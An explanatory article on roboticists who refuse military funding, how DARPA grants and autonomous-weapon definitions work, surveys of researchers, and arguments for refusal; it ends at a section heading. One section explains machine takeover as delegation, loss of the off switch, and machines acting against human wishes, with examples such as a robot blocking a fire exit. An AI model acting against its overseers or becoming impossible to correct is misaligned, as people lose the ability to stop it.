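# Roboticists' objections to military funding and the fear of machine takeover

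## What is military funding of robotics, and what would a machine takeover be?

Military funding of robotics is research money that roboticists receive from defence ministries, armed services, their research agencies or arms companies. It supports a great deal of academic work on machines that sense and act in their surroundings, including many projects that don't involve weapons. Some roboticists refuse to take it, and some have also warned of a machine takeover, a future in which machines rather than humans decide what happens to humanity. The refusals are about who pays for research and what they do with the results, while the warnings are about what happens to human control as machines do more on their own. People easily confuse the two because both bring to mind armed robots.

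### How a military grant works

DARPA, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, is a convenient example because it pays for long-range research of military interest and publishes its procedures. It first issues a public call for proposals, known as a broad agency announcement. Some calls describe a single programme, with technical goals and measures of success, while others list the general interests of a whole office (DARPA, 2023). Laboratories normally have at least 45 days to reply. DARPA may ask for a short abstract first, and it may hold a "Proposers Day", where officials explain what they want and applicants look for partners.

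The programme manager, whom researchers often call the programme officer, is the most important person for an applicant. According to a briefing from the University of Colorado Denver (2017), this official decides which full proposals go to review, selects the reviewers, often acts as one of them, and recommends which proposals to fund. A senior official, usually the head of the manager's office, must then agree. DARPA's guide forbids managers to replace an applicant's ideas with their own or to pass on a competitor's technical solutions. For fundamental research, DARPA adds a security review of the senior staff on any proposal the manager wants to fund.

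Reviewers judge proposals on scientific and technical merit, realistic costs, and contribution to DARPA's mission. The last criterion gives the grant its military character, because excellent robotics research with no conceivable use to the armed forces would score badly on it. In one call for proposals from its Defense Sciences Office, DARPA asked for "revolutionary advances in science, devices, or systems for national security applications" and ruled out work that would mostly yield evolutionary improvements.

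The terms of military funding can change each time a grant is renewed, while the laboratory still depends on the money to support its students. In *Make Robots Not War*, a 2003 Village Voice article, Benjamin Kuipers, then a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, described how this can happen. The first project is harmless. At renewal, the programme officer offers to fund the same research if the proposal includes a military example. At the next renewal, money for pure research is short, but the officer can still support work on applications that the military needs. Later, the researcher regularly visits commanders to convince them that the work will help in the field. This is one man's account of several colleagues' careers, and Kuipers had already stopped taking military funding himself.

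The shift Kuipers describes follows a scale the Pentagon uses in its accounts. The Congressional Research Service's *Department of Defense Research, Development, Test, and Evaluation (RDT&E)* lists eight budget categories, numbered 6.1 to 6.8. Category 6.1 is basic research, which the Department of Defense's *DoD Financial Management Regulation* (2004) defines as systematic study of the fundamentals of phenomena, without specific applications in mind. Category 6.2, applied research, seeks ways to meet a recognised need. The next categories progress from advanced technology to prototypes to complete systems, and 6.7 covers upgrades to systems already in the field or approved for full production, as the National Academies' *U.S. Army Futures Command Research Program Realignment* (2022) explains.

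For a robot that must find its way through an unfamiliar building, basic research would be working out how any machine could build a map from unreliable sensor readings. Applied research would be making the mapping work in thick smoke because soldiers need it to. Weapons development would be fitting it to a particular armed vehicle that an army intends to buy. DARPA may use broad announcements for basic research, for applied research and for development not tied to a specific system. To get a specific system, the government has to issue another kind of request. A roboticist who answers a broad announcement is therefore not signing up to build a particular weapon, although critics argue that calls for basic research still enlist researchers in military work.

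Much of this research is dual use, meaning it serves both civilian and military ends. For example, computer scientists at the University of California, Irvine, built TIPPERS, which combines signals from around a building to work out where people are and how full each floor is. DARPA and the Air Force Research Laboratory paid $5.2 million towards it, according to New University's *Inside UC Irvine’s growing ties to defense-funded research*. The researchers later worked with a Navy centre to adapt the system and demonstrated it on a destroyer during a 2019 exercise.

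### Why robotics attracts the money

Armed forces want machines that can go where a soldier might die. They look for them in universities because, as Klare (2023) points out in *The Pentagon's Quest for Academic Intelligence*, arms companies can supply aircraft and missiles, but much of the expertise in robotics and artificial intelligence is in academic laboratories. The US Army helped create a robotics centre at the University of Texas at Austin, and the Air Force gave the University of Dayton's research institute an $88 million contract for work on autonomous aircraft. Klare wants universities to question such arrangements, though university managers mostly welcome them.

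Illah Nourbakhsh, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University who declined military money, told The Village Voice that robotics received much more of it than other kinds of computer science. DARPA can wait longer for results than most companies, which suits a field whose machines take years to develop.

For the 2027 fiscal year, the Pentagon requested $53.6 billion in mandatory funding and $1.0 billion in discretionary funding for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026). The discretionary funding goes through yearly appropriations, while the mandatory funding, nearly all of the request, depends on a separate budget bill. Congress had enacted neither by 3 September 2026. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the $53.6 billion would cover buying, operating and maintaining unmanned systems, as well as training,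 so university research could be only a small part of it. Requests are still clearly rising, since the Pentagon had sought $13.4 billion for autonomous systems a year earlier, according to DefenseScoop (2026).

### One drone at three settings

Autonomy is a machine's ability to choose and carry out actions without a human deciding each one. It comes in degrees, and a machine can have more of it for one task than for another. A drone might circle above a road, for example, carrying a camera, a missile and software that recognises military trucks.

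With a human *in the loop*, a drone's software marks a truck on the operator's screen, and the drone fires only if the operator approves.

With a human *on the loop*, the software marks the truck and starts a countdown, and the drone fires when the countdown ends unless the operator cancels. The drone therefore fires even if the operator is asleep. An alert operator still has to notice a mistake and react in time, so the value of the veto depends on the length of the countdown.

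When the human is *out of the loop*, the operator chooses an area and a type of target and launches the drone, but cannot then approve or cancel its attacks. There may be no radio link.

The aircraft, the missile and the recognition software could be identical in all three cases, and the drone might steer itself in each. Readers may therefore learn little about who decides on an attack from a news report of an "autonomous drone". With some military drones, a remote operator makes every decision about targets and force, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Public information does not always show how far humans took part in a given strike.

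An *autonomous weapon* is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The imaginary drone meets this definition with the human out of the loop. On a plain reading, it also does so with the human on the loop, since the attack goes ahead if the operator does nothing. Diplomats have discussed such weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. The treaty's expert group on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) gives a draft definition in its *Rolling text* (2025), which describes a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention.

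Under both definitions, the person who activates the weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. A weapon can qualify if it simply strikes whatever matches a preset sensor pattern. Neither definition mentions artificial intelligence or a humanoid shape. Countries are already developing and using such weapons, AFP reported in The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

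Many critics want autonomous weapons to be subject to *meaningful human control*. Roughly, this means that humans must understand, decide on and answer for each use of force, though how much that requires is disputed. Negotiators use the phrase "context appropriate human judgment and control", according to a Reuters report in ThePrint. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) records that delegations were still debating the phrase's meaning in September 2025.

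The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes realistic testing and adequately predictable, reliable targeting functions as essential to meaningful human control. Turkey's delegation gave a looser reading, recorded in a UN transcript. It said that references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. In the case of the drone above the road, someone chose the area and the type of target, but whether that person controlled the strike on one particular truck, perhaps hours later, depends on which reading one accepts.

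In November 2026, governments gave the expert group two more years to develop an international instrument but did not authorize it to negotiate a binding treaty, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

### Three things that people call a takeover

The word "takeover" suggests a revolt, but writers also use it for developments in which no machine rebels.

One is *delegation*, in which humans hand a decision to a machine because it is faster, cheaper or better at the job. For example, a bank might let software approve loans, and a general might let software choose the order in which air defences fire. The machine decides in the sense that its output determines what happens, but the humans chose this arrangement and can reverse it as long as they keep the authority, the skill and a workable alternative.

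Another is the *loss of the off switch*, or *loss of control*, a state in which humans can no longer correct or stop a machine system that they depend on or that affects them. The obstacle may be technical, as when a machine is out of radio contact or software has spread to computers that its owners do not control. It may also be dependence. If a hospital cannot run without a certain system, its staff may be able to turn it off but have no acceptable way of doing so. Loss of control requires no hostile intention, and can occur when a system keeps doing exactly what its designers wanted after everyone else has changed their mind.

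The last is *action against human wishes*, in which a machine pursues a result that the people responsible for it do not want. Its designers may have specified the goal badly, or training may have produced a goal that nobody specified. This need not involve a loss of control either. A warehouse robot that blocks the fire exit to shorten its route is acting against human wishes, but somebody can still unplug it.

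These developments can occur separately, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others. For example, banks can automate many decisions without anyone losing the power to switch the software off, and a machine can disobey in a laboratory test without being able to resist the people running the test. A takeover in the full sense is the extreme case of loss of control, in which machines decide what happens to humanity and humans cannot take the decision back. Delegation can lead to it, and so can machines that act against human wishes and are able to prevent correction.

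### How the two worries are related

Objecting to military funding does not entail fearing a machine takeover, or vice versa. Steve Potter, a neuroscientist in Atlanta who built robots controlled by living rat neurons, told The Village Voice that he refused military money because he would rather the military "run out of reasons to keep existing". He objected to the purposes of the machines' owners, so his reason would still hold even if every machine were proven to obey them forever.

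A researcher could also consistently think a takeover likely and accept a defence grant, either to work on reliable shutdown mechanisms or because a takeover seems more likely to begin in a commercial laboratory than in an army. Refusing the grant would do nothing about a civilian system that was out of control.

Autonomous weapons raise both worries. For people who object to military research, they are a clear example of what the funding can produce, a machine built to attack. For people who fear a takeover, they let a machine decide whether to use force, in situations where an enemy's speed may make it dangerous to switch the machine off. Kevin Warwick, a British cybernetics researcher, built one of his takeover scenarios around automated defence. The two objections are still distinct, because showing that a drone always obeys orders would partly reassure someone who fears machines but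 not someone who objects to the orders.

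## Which roboticists have refused military money, and how common is the objection?

Only a handful of roboticists have said in public that they refuse military money. Some decline all military funding, however harmless the project (*blanket refusal*), while others decline only certain military projects, such as weapons (*selective refusal*). The distinction affects any estimate of how common the objection is, because a researcher who would never build a weapon may be happy to take a navy's money for a mapping robot.

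### Norbert Wiener and the missile engineer

A famous early refusal concerned a paper rather than money. A research scientist who was working on controlled missiles at an American aircraft company asked Norbert Wiener, a mathematician whose ideas had shaped the theory of communication and control on which robotics later drew, for a copy of a paper. Wiener had written it during the Second World War for the National Defense Research Committee, a US government body. He refused to send it in an open letter, *A Scientist Rebels*, published in the Atlantic Monthly in 1947.

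Technology and Society's *Speaking Out against Socially Destructive Technologies* recounts that Wiener had developed a prototype of an automatic anti-aircraft gun during the war. The bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki persuaded him that passing on scientific information was not necessarily an innocent act, and he thought guided missiles could only serve to kill foreign civilians indiscriminately. He conceded that his refusal would not stop the project and called it a protest *pro forma*, since the government owned the paper and the company could ask the government for it.

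Wiener announced that he did not expect to publish any future work that might do damage in the hands of "irresponsible militarists". According to The New York Review of Books' *Norbert Wiener*, he adopted a much wider rule after the nuclear attacks, which was to have nothing to do with either government or industry. He acknowledged that withholding his work harmed scholarship, because it broke a custom of giving scientific information to anyone who seriously asked for it. He also admitted that he was now censoring his own ideas, but he preferred that to a censorship in which he had no part.

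The Atlantic's editor introduced Wiener's indignation as typical of many American scientists who had served their country during the war. The mood may not have lasted. General Leslie Groves, who directed the atomic bomb programme, later remarked that after about six months of freedom the scientists' feet "began to itch" and that almost all of them returned to government research. The Village Voice took the remark from Robert Jungk's 1958 history of the atomic scientists. Groves had an obvious interest in believing that objectors change their minds, and he was talking about physicists. But if he was roughly right, public indignation is a poor guide to how many people will go on refusing.

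### Three roboticists who turned down the money

Benjamin Kuipers took DARPA money before he refused it. As a graduate student at MIT, he worked on the cognitive map, a computational representation of a robot's surroundings that the robot builds from its sensor data alone. DARPA then funded a postdoctoral year. According to Mackenzie's *A Focus on Trust*, a profile in Swarthmore College's magazine, when Kuipers looked for further support, he realised that his only prospective sponsors wanted the technology for cruise missiles. The same technology could help either a hospital cart or a missile work out where it is from its own sensors.

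Kuipers resolved never to accept military money again, even for benign projects. Trinity News, a student newspaper in Dublin, quotes him as acknowledging that military agencies do fund virtuous research. He declined it anyway because "a testimony has to be clear and visible to be useful". *Testimony* is a word that Quakers use for living out a belief in public, and Kuipers had joined the Society of Friends in 1975. His rule about grants came from an objection to war that he had held since before he worked on robots. During the Vietnam War, he applied for conscientious objector status and decided that he would go to jail if the draft board turned him down. The board approved his application.

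Accounts differ on how much the rule hurt Kuipers's career. The Village Voice reported that he had to switch from cognitive maps to artificial intelligence in medicine, because the only agency interested in his research wanted to build smart cruise missiles. Mackenzie writes that Kuipers had plenty of other projects in his field and later supervised 32 doctoral students at the University of Texas and five more at the University of Michigan. Both accounts could be right. Kuipers lost his research topic at the start of his career, when a change of direction is risky, and then did well with other topics. His success is weak evidence of how refusing military money usually affects a career, though, because a young researcher who refused it and found no other funding would probably have left the field and would not have been profiled in a magazine.

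Steve Potter, the neuroscientist in Atlanta, had an easier time finding other funders. His laboratory, shared by Emory University and Georgia Tech, built the Hybrot, one of his rat-neuron robots. The Office of Naval Research, the US Navy's funding agency, had long supported work of this kind. Sandia National Laboratory offered Potter what he called "some thousands of dollars" because its officials thought his project was cool, but he declined. When people told him about other grants that would suit his work, he checked the source of the money and dropped the ones from DARPA.

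Potter treated Sandia's money as military funding because most of its work concerns nuclear weapons and military technology, although Sandia belongs to the Department of Energy and its money is not military funding on a strict definition. He relied instead on the National Institutes of Health, the National Science Foundation, and other foundations and civilian groups. Refusing military money seems to have harmed him less than it harmed Kuipers, perhaps because a scientist who grows brain cells can apply to a large civilian agency for medical research. Kuipers could find nobody outside the armed forces who wanted to pay for robot maps.

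Potter traced his attitude to his father, who spent his career at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory and worked on side-looking radar. The engineers said they would use it to map Venus, and they did, but according to Potter the same technology later steered cruise missiles. Potter knew that refusing military money would not keep the Hybrot from being put to similar use, because the Pentagon could read whatever he published. When The Village Voice's reporter asked how his work might fit into a weapon, he declined to answer and said he would hold the reporter personally responsible for the consequences of guessing. He refused both military money and requests for information that might help build weapons, and the second refusal is close to Wiener's.

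Illah Nourbakhsh of Carnegie Mellon University also declined military funding, although The Village Voice did not report any particular offer he turned down or what he lost by refusing. He ran the Personal Rover Project, which made low-cost autonomous robots, and was able to employ full-time staff on it. One of them, a recent graduate named Emily Hamner, was glad not to be working on a "killer robot", but the laboratory's avoidance of military money was not why she had joined. She would look at the specifics of a job with a military sponsor and might accept it if she thought the technology's benefits outweighed its potential harm. She did not think she would take a job training a shooting robot to recognise human targets.

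Hamner is a clear example of a selective refuser, but her view is not a weaker version of Potter's. She said she would rather work in another area of computer science if the projects she objected to were the only way to earn enough in robotics. That would be a greater sacrifice than Potter's, since he had given up some grants but was still doing the research he wanted to do. However, Hamner had not yet faced that choice.

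Other researchers took military money and defended the decision. In *Why I took military funding*, the artificial intelligence researcher Joanna Bryson (2016) describes security as whatever assures that a collective continues to exist, including making sure that few people think it worthwhile to damage it. Although she accepted the funding, she also questions the armed forces' role and asks whether a destabilised world and its arms merchants reinforce each other.

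### A Japanese start-up and a resignation from OpenAI

The founders of SCHAFT, a Japanese robot maker, reportedly left the University of Tokyo so that they could take DARPA money. Kuipers, by contrast, changed his topic to avoid military funding. If the report about SCHAFT is accurate, it suggests that counting individual objectors would miss the influence of universities. Where a university discourages military work, its staff may go without the money whether or not they object to it, and those who want it have to leave.

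Caitlin Kalinowski, who worked on robotics at OpenAI, had no grant to decline, but she resigned in March 2026 over the company's agreement with the Pentagon. Her resignation came during a wider dispute about what AI companies should let the armed forces do with their systems. OpenAI corrected accounts of her role at the company. Kalinowski said that AI has a place in national security, so, like Hamner, she refuses selectively. Her statement would not rule out a different military project on different terms.

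Resigning is a more drastic step than declining a grant. An academic who turns down a sponsor keeps their job and laboratory and can seek funding elsewhere. An employee who disagrees with a contract can argue against it internally or resign, but resigning means losing their salary and any say in how the company carries out the contract.

### Is fear of a takeover among their reasons?

Wiener, Kuipers, Potter and Hamner all objected because of what people would do with the technology, and none of them gave a machine takeover as a reason. In his letter, Wiener feared that scientists who work on weapons end up giving unlimited power to the people they least trust to use it. That is almost the opposite of a takeover, in which those people would lose their power along with everyone else. Wiener warned about machines themselves elsewhere, but he did not give that as a reason for keeping his paper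 from the missile engineer.

As Kuipers approached retirement age, he began to study how robots and other AI systems could behave ethically and earn human trust, a problem that also worries people who fear a takeover. By then he had been refusing military money for decades. Kalinowski resigned over a specific agreement between a company and a customer.

*No Evil Robots*, a partly playful web page on the site of Simon Fraser University's computing school in Canada, links the two worries most clearly. It tells robotics researchers that they can choose whether to build autonomous killer robots, and that if nobody builds them, "they can't take over the world". The page also argues, more soberly, that people who deploy robot weapons face less personal risk and may feel less responsible for the deaths, which could lead to more frequent use. Even this page advises researchers only to refuse a kind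 of work, so they could follow its advice and still take a military grant for a robot that clears rubble.

### Why nobody can simply count the refusers

When The Village Voice asked prominent scientists in 2003 whether they knew anyone who refused military money, most could not think of a name. Richard Roberts, a Nobel laureate in medicine, said nobody immediately came to mind. Steven Weinberg, a Nobel laureate in physics, remembered many people refusing during the Vietnam War but knew of nobody doing so anymore. Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists didn't know of anyone who refused Defense Department funding outright, and said many fields had no alternative. Nourbakhsh himself said far more people in robotics took the money than refused it.

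These answers are good evidence that open refusal was rare, but they don't establish how rare. Aftergood said he knew of no refusers, yet the article that quotes him describes three. A researcher who quietly skips a DARPA call leaves no record of it, so even colleagues may never know. Some refusals also have nothing to do with war. Several scientists told The Village Voice that certain universities and individuals avoid classified projects because they want other researchers to be able to review their data. Someone looking only at a laboratory's grants could easily mistake this for a moral objection.

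Researchers who take military money may still disapprove of it. Roberts thought that most biologists who came across "polluted money" would probably use it and look for some way to feel good about it. The pressure to do so was considerable at the time. The US House of Representatives' budget for 2004 would have raised federal research spending by $8.4 billion, with 90 per cent of the increase going to the Defense and Homeland Security departments. Objection can therefore be much more common than refusal, and the way to find out how common it is is to ask people what they think.

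### What roboticists said in 2007

Lilia Moshkina and Ronald Arkin, of Georgia Tech's Mobile Robot Laboratory, surveyed people online about robots that can use lethal force, with funding from the US Army Research Office (*Lethality and Autonomous Systems*, 2007). When the survey closed in October 2007, they had 430 usable responses, including 234 from people who said they had experience in robotics research. The others had military or policymaking experience, or had none of the three and were counted as the general public. The groups overlap, and 27 per cent of the roboticists had a military background.

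Respondents considered three ways of fighting: a human soldier, a robot as an extension of a soldier who controlled it, and an autonomous robot that made its own decisions, including decisions to use lethal force. They said how far they agreed that each was acceptable in six roles, such as reconnaissance, guarding prisoners and direct combat. They then did the same for broad situations, such as open warfare and covert operations, in questions that mentioned taking human life. The table gives the percentage who agreed or strongly agreed, averaged across the roles and across the situations.

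| | Roboticists, roles | Public, roles | Roboticists, situations | Public, situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human soldier | 86% | 80% | 65% | 64% |
| Robot under a soldier's control | 74% | 70% | 54% | 49% |
| Autonomous robot | 53% | 43% | 31% | 25% |

When the question mentioned taking life, only 31 per cent of roboticists accepted an autonomous robot, while 65 per cent accepted a human soldier in the same situations. The difference of 34 percentage points is a better measure of how much autonomy itself put roboticists off than the 69 per cent who did not accept the robot, because 35 per cent did not accept the soldier either. Some of that 35 per cent were neutral, and others presumably objected to the killing itself.

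Acceptance also varied widely with the robot's role. About 88 per cent of roboticists accepted an autonomous robot for reconnaissance, while 31 per cent accepted one for crowd control. Moshkina and Arkin suggest that people are less willing to accept robots in roles they expect to involve force against non-combatants.

If a robot under a soldier's control made a lethal error, 42 per cent of the roboticists surveyed would have held its designer significantly responsible. For an autonomous robot, the figure was 71 per cent. The survey also found that 67 per cent thought using robots would make wars easier to start, but roboticists were somewhat more willing than the general public to accept both soldier-controlled and autonomous robots.

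The results need careful interpretation, partly because the question about roles specified that the autonomous robot would operate under the same rules of engagement as a human soldier. Someone who doubted that any robot could follow such rules had to set that doubt aside to answer. Moshkina and Arkin also measured what people would accept on a battlefield. A roboticist might accept armed robots but refuse to build them, or want them banned but take army money for other work.

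The sample is another difficulty, because nearly all the people invited to take the survey had asked for an invitation after seeing an announcement. Moshkina and Arkin report that 82 per cent of those invited responded, but when they emailed 268 state legislators who had not asked, only 5 per cent replied. They advertised to roboticists through a professional society's newsletter and magazine, and at conferences and a robot football tournament. They believed that this reached much of the profession, and that the roboticists' answers were therefore the least biased. Much of the profession may plausibly have heard about the survey, but the roboticists still had to volunteer. *No Evil Robots* and announcements for readers of a military history magazine both linked to the survey, so enthusiasts could have come from both sides.

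Eighty-seven people also gave responses too incomplete to use, and 43 per cent of them stopped where the questions about acceptable roles and situations began. Moshkina and Arkin attribute this to discomfort with the subject. If they are right, the results leave out a few dozen people who may have disliked lethal robots more than most.

### What AI researchers said in 2019 and 2020

In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) surveyed researchers from a list instead of waiting for volunteers. In September and October 2019 they emailed 3,030 researchers with papers accepted at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, and 524 (17 per cent) completed at least part of the survey. These researchers work on software that learns from data. Some of that software is used in robots, but the sample does not represent roboticists.

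Each respondent saw two of three military applications of AI and said how far they supported or opposed *other* researchers working on them. For lethal autonomous weapons, 58 per cent were strongly opposed, compared with 6 per cent for logistics algorithms, which help an army move and store its supplies. Zhang and colleagues also asked what respondents would do if their own organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons. Some 31 per cent said they would resign or threaten to, and 25 per cent said they would speak out publicly, in the media or online.

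The gap between 58 per cent and 6 per cent is the best evidence in these surveys of how common each kind of refusal is. Most people who strongly oppose work on autonomous weapons evidently do not object as strongly to everything an army might fund. Hamner's position appears to be widespread, and Kuipers's and Potter's much rarer. Even the 6 per cent is an uncertain guide to blanket refusal, because people can strongly oppose a project without refusing all of the sponsor's money, or refuse the money themselves without objecting when colleagues take it.

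The 31 per cent were saying what they would do about a hypothetical decision. The figure also combines resigning with threatening to resign, which is much easier, so it is weak evidence that a third of a laboratory would walk out. It does suggest that a manager who proposed such work in 2019 could have expected serious trouble from the staff.

The response rate was 17 per cent, and if people with strong feelings about AI ethics were more likely to take part, 58 per cent is too high. If nobody who ignored the email was strongly opposed, the true figure would be about 10 per cent. That extreme case is very unlikely, since people had other reasons to answer. The survey covered many topics besides weapons and offered a chance of winning a $250 gift card. The large difference between weapons and logistics is also harder to explain by who chose to reply, because the same pool of respondents answered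 both questions.

A survey by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology seems at first to contradict these results. Of the 160 AI professionals in the survey, published in 2020, 38 per cent had a positive view of working with the Defense Department and about 40 per cent were neutral, which leaves only around a fifth with a negative view. RAND, an American research organisation, received 1,178 responses to its own survey, but only 1.1 per cent of the people it contacted replied, so the large number of responses is little protection against bias.

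The surveys seem to disagree mostly because they ask about different things. People asked about "the Defense Department" may think of a huge employer that buys medical research and payroll software as well as missiles, while "lethal autonomous weapons" makes them think of one product, the one they like least. An engineer could be neutral about the department, relaxed about logistics and ready to resign over the weapon, and so add to the reassuring figure in one survey and the alarming figure in another without being inconsistent.

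The samples also differ. Zhang and colleagues questioned researchers who had published papers. Many were at universities, and many worked outside the United States, so for some the Pentagon was a foreign military. Moshkina and Arkin's respondents answered twelve years earlier, and more than a quarter of the roboticists among them had military experience.

All of these surveys predate the use of autonomous drones and ground robots in the war in Ukraine, and the public arguments of 2026 between the Pentagon and AI companies. Some researchers may have become more hostile after seeing what the weapons do, while others, particularly in Europe, may have decided that their country needs them. We cannot tell from these surveys which effect was larger.

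### What the public said in January 2026

Evidence about the general public is more recent. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) analysed a January 2026 Ipsos survey of 9,000 people, 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated six military uses of AI on a seven-point scale from "not at all appropriate" to "completely appropriate". Three uses were not lethal: finding enemy supply routes in satellite images, recommending safe evacuation routes, and controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications. The other three were identifying targets for air strikes, suggesting attack options during combat, and running a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention.

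In every country, people preferred the non-lethal uses to the lethal ones and rated the system that kills without human intervention lowest. But most respondents did not reject that system outright. Its average rating fell below the midpoint of the scale only in the United Kingdom, at 3.89. The scale runs from 1 to 7, so its midpoint is 4, although Jungherr and colleagues give it as 3.5 at one point. They add that their example was a defensive system, and that ratings of an offensive one would probably have been more closely related to whether people object to lethal autonomy in principle.

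Both the public and the AI researchers drew the line at lethal force without human oversight, but the researchers seem to have felt more strongly about it. Part of the difference may come from the questions, since it is easier to call a defensive system appropriate than to support people who spend their careers developing autonomous weapons. Different attitudes to the armed forces probably contribute too. When Zhang and colleagues asked researchers working in the United States how much they trusted the US military to develop and use AI in the public's interest, the average answer was 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 3. The American public averaged 1.56 on a similar question in 2018.

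Jungherr and colleagues also asked respondents whether machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control, and whether lethal autonomous weapons were morally unacceptable. People who agreed with such statements supported the fully autonomous system less, but they were about as supportive as other respondents of the six military uses of AI taken together. Belief that AI benefits society was a far better predictor of overall support, and people who were more willing to use military force in general were also more supportive.

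Jungherr and colleagues found that respondents who were more afraid of AI tended to be somewhat more supportive of military AI, after allowing for their other attitudes. The researchers had expected the opposite. The link held even for the system that destroys enemy units on its own. Perhaps people who consider AI dangerous also think it powerful, and don't want their country to be without it when rivals have it. Or some respondents may regard AI as important and rate both its benefits and its risks highly. A single survey cannot distinguish between these explanations. The measure of fear also covered unemployment, the manipulation of voters, a loss of control over people's lives, and threats to the existence of humanity, so it mixes fear of a takeover with fear of losing a job.

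## Do the reasons for refusing hold up?

Kuipers, Potter and other refusers objected to what people would do with their machines. That objection alone doesn't explain why anyone should turn down a military grant for a harmless project. Refusers and their sympathisers have offered several further arguments to link the sponsor's money to the sponsor's wars. How much each argument justifies often depends on whether a person thinks war can ever be right.

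### Pacifists and everyone else

The Village Voice described Kuipers and Potter as avowed pacifists and pointed out that most people are not. A pacifist's argument for refusing is short:

1. Fighting a war is always wrong.
2. Armed forces exist to fight wars or to threaten them.
3. It is wrong to help an organisation whose purpose is wrong.
4. So it is wrong to do research for the armed forces.

The obvious objection is that a country under attack may defend itself. According to Horgan's *Should Scientists and Engineers Resist Taking Military Money?*, Jonathan Moreno, a bioethicist who has written about military neuroscience, holds that the United States may defend itself and seek advantages over potential enemies, and that some new weapons could be more humane than bombs. If he is right, the first premise is false, and somebody has to develop the defenders' equipment.

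A pacifist can reply that preparing for war makes war more likely. Quantum Scientists for Disarmament (2026), a group of physicists who oppose all military funding of research, argue that the doctrine of peace through strength too often led to devastating conflicts in the twentieth century. They do not weigh those conflicts against cases where deterrence may have worked. They also assert that nobody has ever built weapons in order not to use them, although supporters of nuclear deterrence claim to do that.

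Even a convinced pacifist might doubt the third premise. Borenstein (1989), in *My life as a NATO collaborator*, describes himself as a pacifist who abhors all violence. When he told a military officer that some of the officer's ideas were extremely dangerous, the officer replied that this was a reason to come and explain the dangers. *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses at universities* (2025) argues for civil clauses, which commit a university to civilian research, but it distinguishes arms control and the verification of disarmament from developing material for weapons. Pacifism is therefore a strong reason to refuse most military money, but it does not by itself rule out a grant for a robot that counts warheads to verify disarmament.

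Researchers who accept that a country can justly defend itself need a different argument for refusing military funding. They can argue that some wars and some ways of fighting are wrong, and that researchers cannot control which wars a sponsor will fight with their results. On this view, they should decline work that would do great harm in the wrong hands.

The rector of a German institution wanted universities to do more military research in defence of freedom and democracy. Quantum Scientists for Disarmament reply that far-right movements are growing across Europe, and that an authoritarian government could inherit whatever a liberal one had developed. However, such a government would inherit civilian technology too, and a democracy that neglected its defences might lose its freedom to a neighbour. The argument is strongest for tools that a government could turn on its own people, such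 as drones that track individuals through a crowd. It hardly applies to a robot that clears mines, so it supports selective refusal.

### The dilemma on Potter's bulletin board

Potter kept a slip of paper on his bulletin board with a saying of the Australian philosopher John Passmore, which he knew by way of the astronomer Carl Sagan. It concerns researchers who take money from a body such as the Office of Naval Research, and it amounts to this:

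1. A researcher knows either that the work will be useless to the Navy or that it will be useful.
2. A researcher who knows that it will be useless is cheating the Navy.
3. A researcher who knows that it will be useful must take responsibility for the outcome.
4. So the researcher is either a cheat or responsible for what the Navy does with the work.

The first premise leaves out people who do not know how the military will use their work. Tony Tether, DARPA's director in 2003, spoke fondly of technologies "whose exact military uses are not clear, but their usefulness is". But his remark also partly supports Passmore. A roboticist who expects the armed forces to find some use for a machine bears less responsibility than a missile designer, but cannot claim complete ignorance.

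Useless work does not always cheat the funder, either. Baez (2021) quotes the mathematician Saunders Mac Lane, who thanked the Air Force's research office in a 1963 book for its "lively understanding of basic science". If the officials knew they were funding pure mathematics, Mac Lane did not deceive them. This defence became harder to use after 1969, when Congress passed the Mansfield amendment. Thurston (1987) explains in *Military funding in mathematics* that the amendment required the military to fund only projects directly related to its mission. DARPA still judges proposals partly on their contribution to its mission, and an applicant who claims such a contribution without believing in it is cheating in Passmore's sense.

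Responsibility for the outcome of useful work is a reason to refuse only if the outcome is bad. Captain John Hobday of the Office of Naval Research gave The Village Voice the examples of artificial blood and a detector for chemical and biological agents that could save lives on the New York subway. Many researchers would gladly take responsibility for either. The dilemma therefore needs the further premise that the outcome will be bad. A pacifist can argue this about almost any project, on the grounds that even artificial blood helps an army keep fighting. Anyone else has to argue it project by project, which again leads to selective refusal.

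Bryson reasoned in roughly this way. She took a job in England largely because she did not want to seek money for battlefield robotics, which she says was all the United States funded in her area of artificial intelligence between 2000 and 2002. In 2008, the military approached her about research on cultural variation, and she accepted. She thought many Afghans and Iraqis had died because American planners failed to understand how culture affects behaviour. She could not be sure that planners would use better research to spare people, but she had at least considered what each project was likely to do.

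Bryson also doubted that researchers could avoid complicity by refusing money. She puts her code online for anyone to use, so she may already be affecting where bombs fall. When she said this to an acquaintance who studied the evolution of language, the woman angrily replied that she had chosen that subject because nobody could use it for good or bad. But Bryson's proposal to the Air Force drew on her own research into the same subject.

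If complicity means benefiting an army, publishing a method for building robot maps makes a researcher about equally complicit whoever funded the work. The objector should then worry more about topics than sponsors. Leinster (2020), in *The Lie of “It’s Just Math”*, reports that Jade Master urged fellow mathematicians to stop letting the military benefit from their work, a demand that goes beyond refusing military funding.

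Refusers can still point to a difference between publishing something anyone may use and working for a particular customer. A military sponsor helps choose the problem, receives reports and can ask for changes. This involvement matters much more when researchers are adapting a robot to a soldier's needs than when they are proving a theorem. The complicity argument is therefore a good reason to refuse applied military projects but a weak reason to refuse basic research, unless that research is more applied than it appears.

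### From a harmless grant to the commander's office

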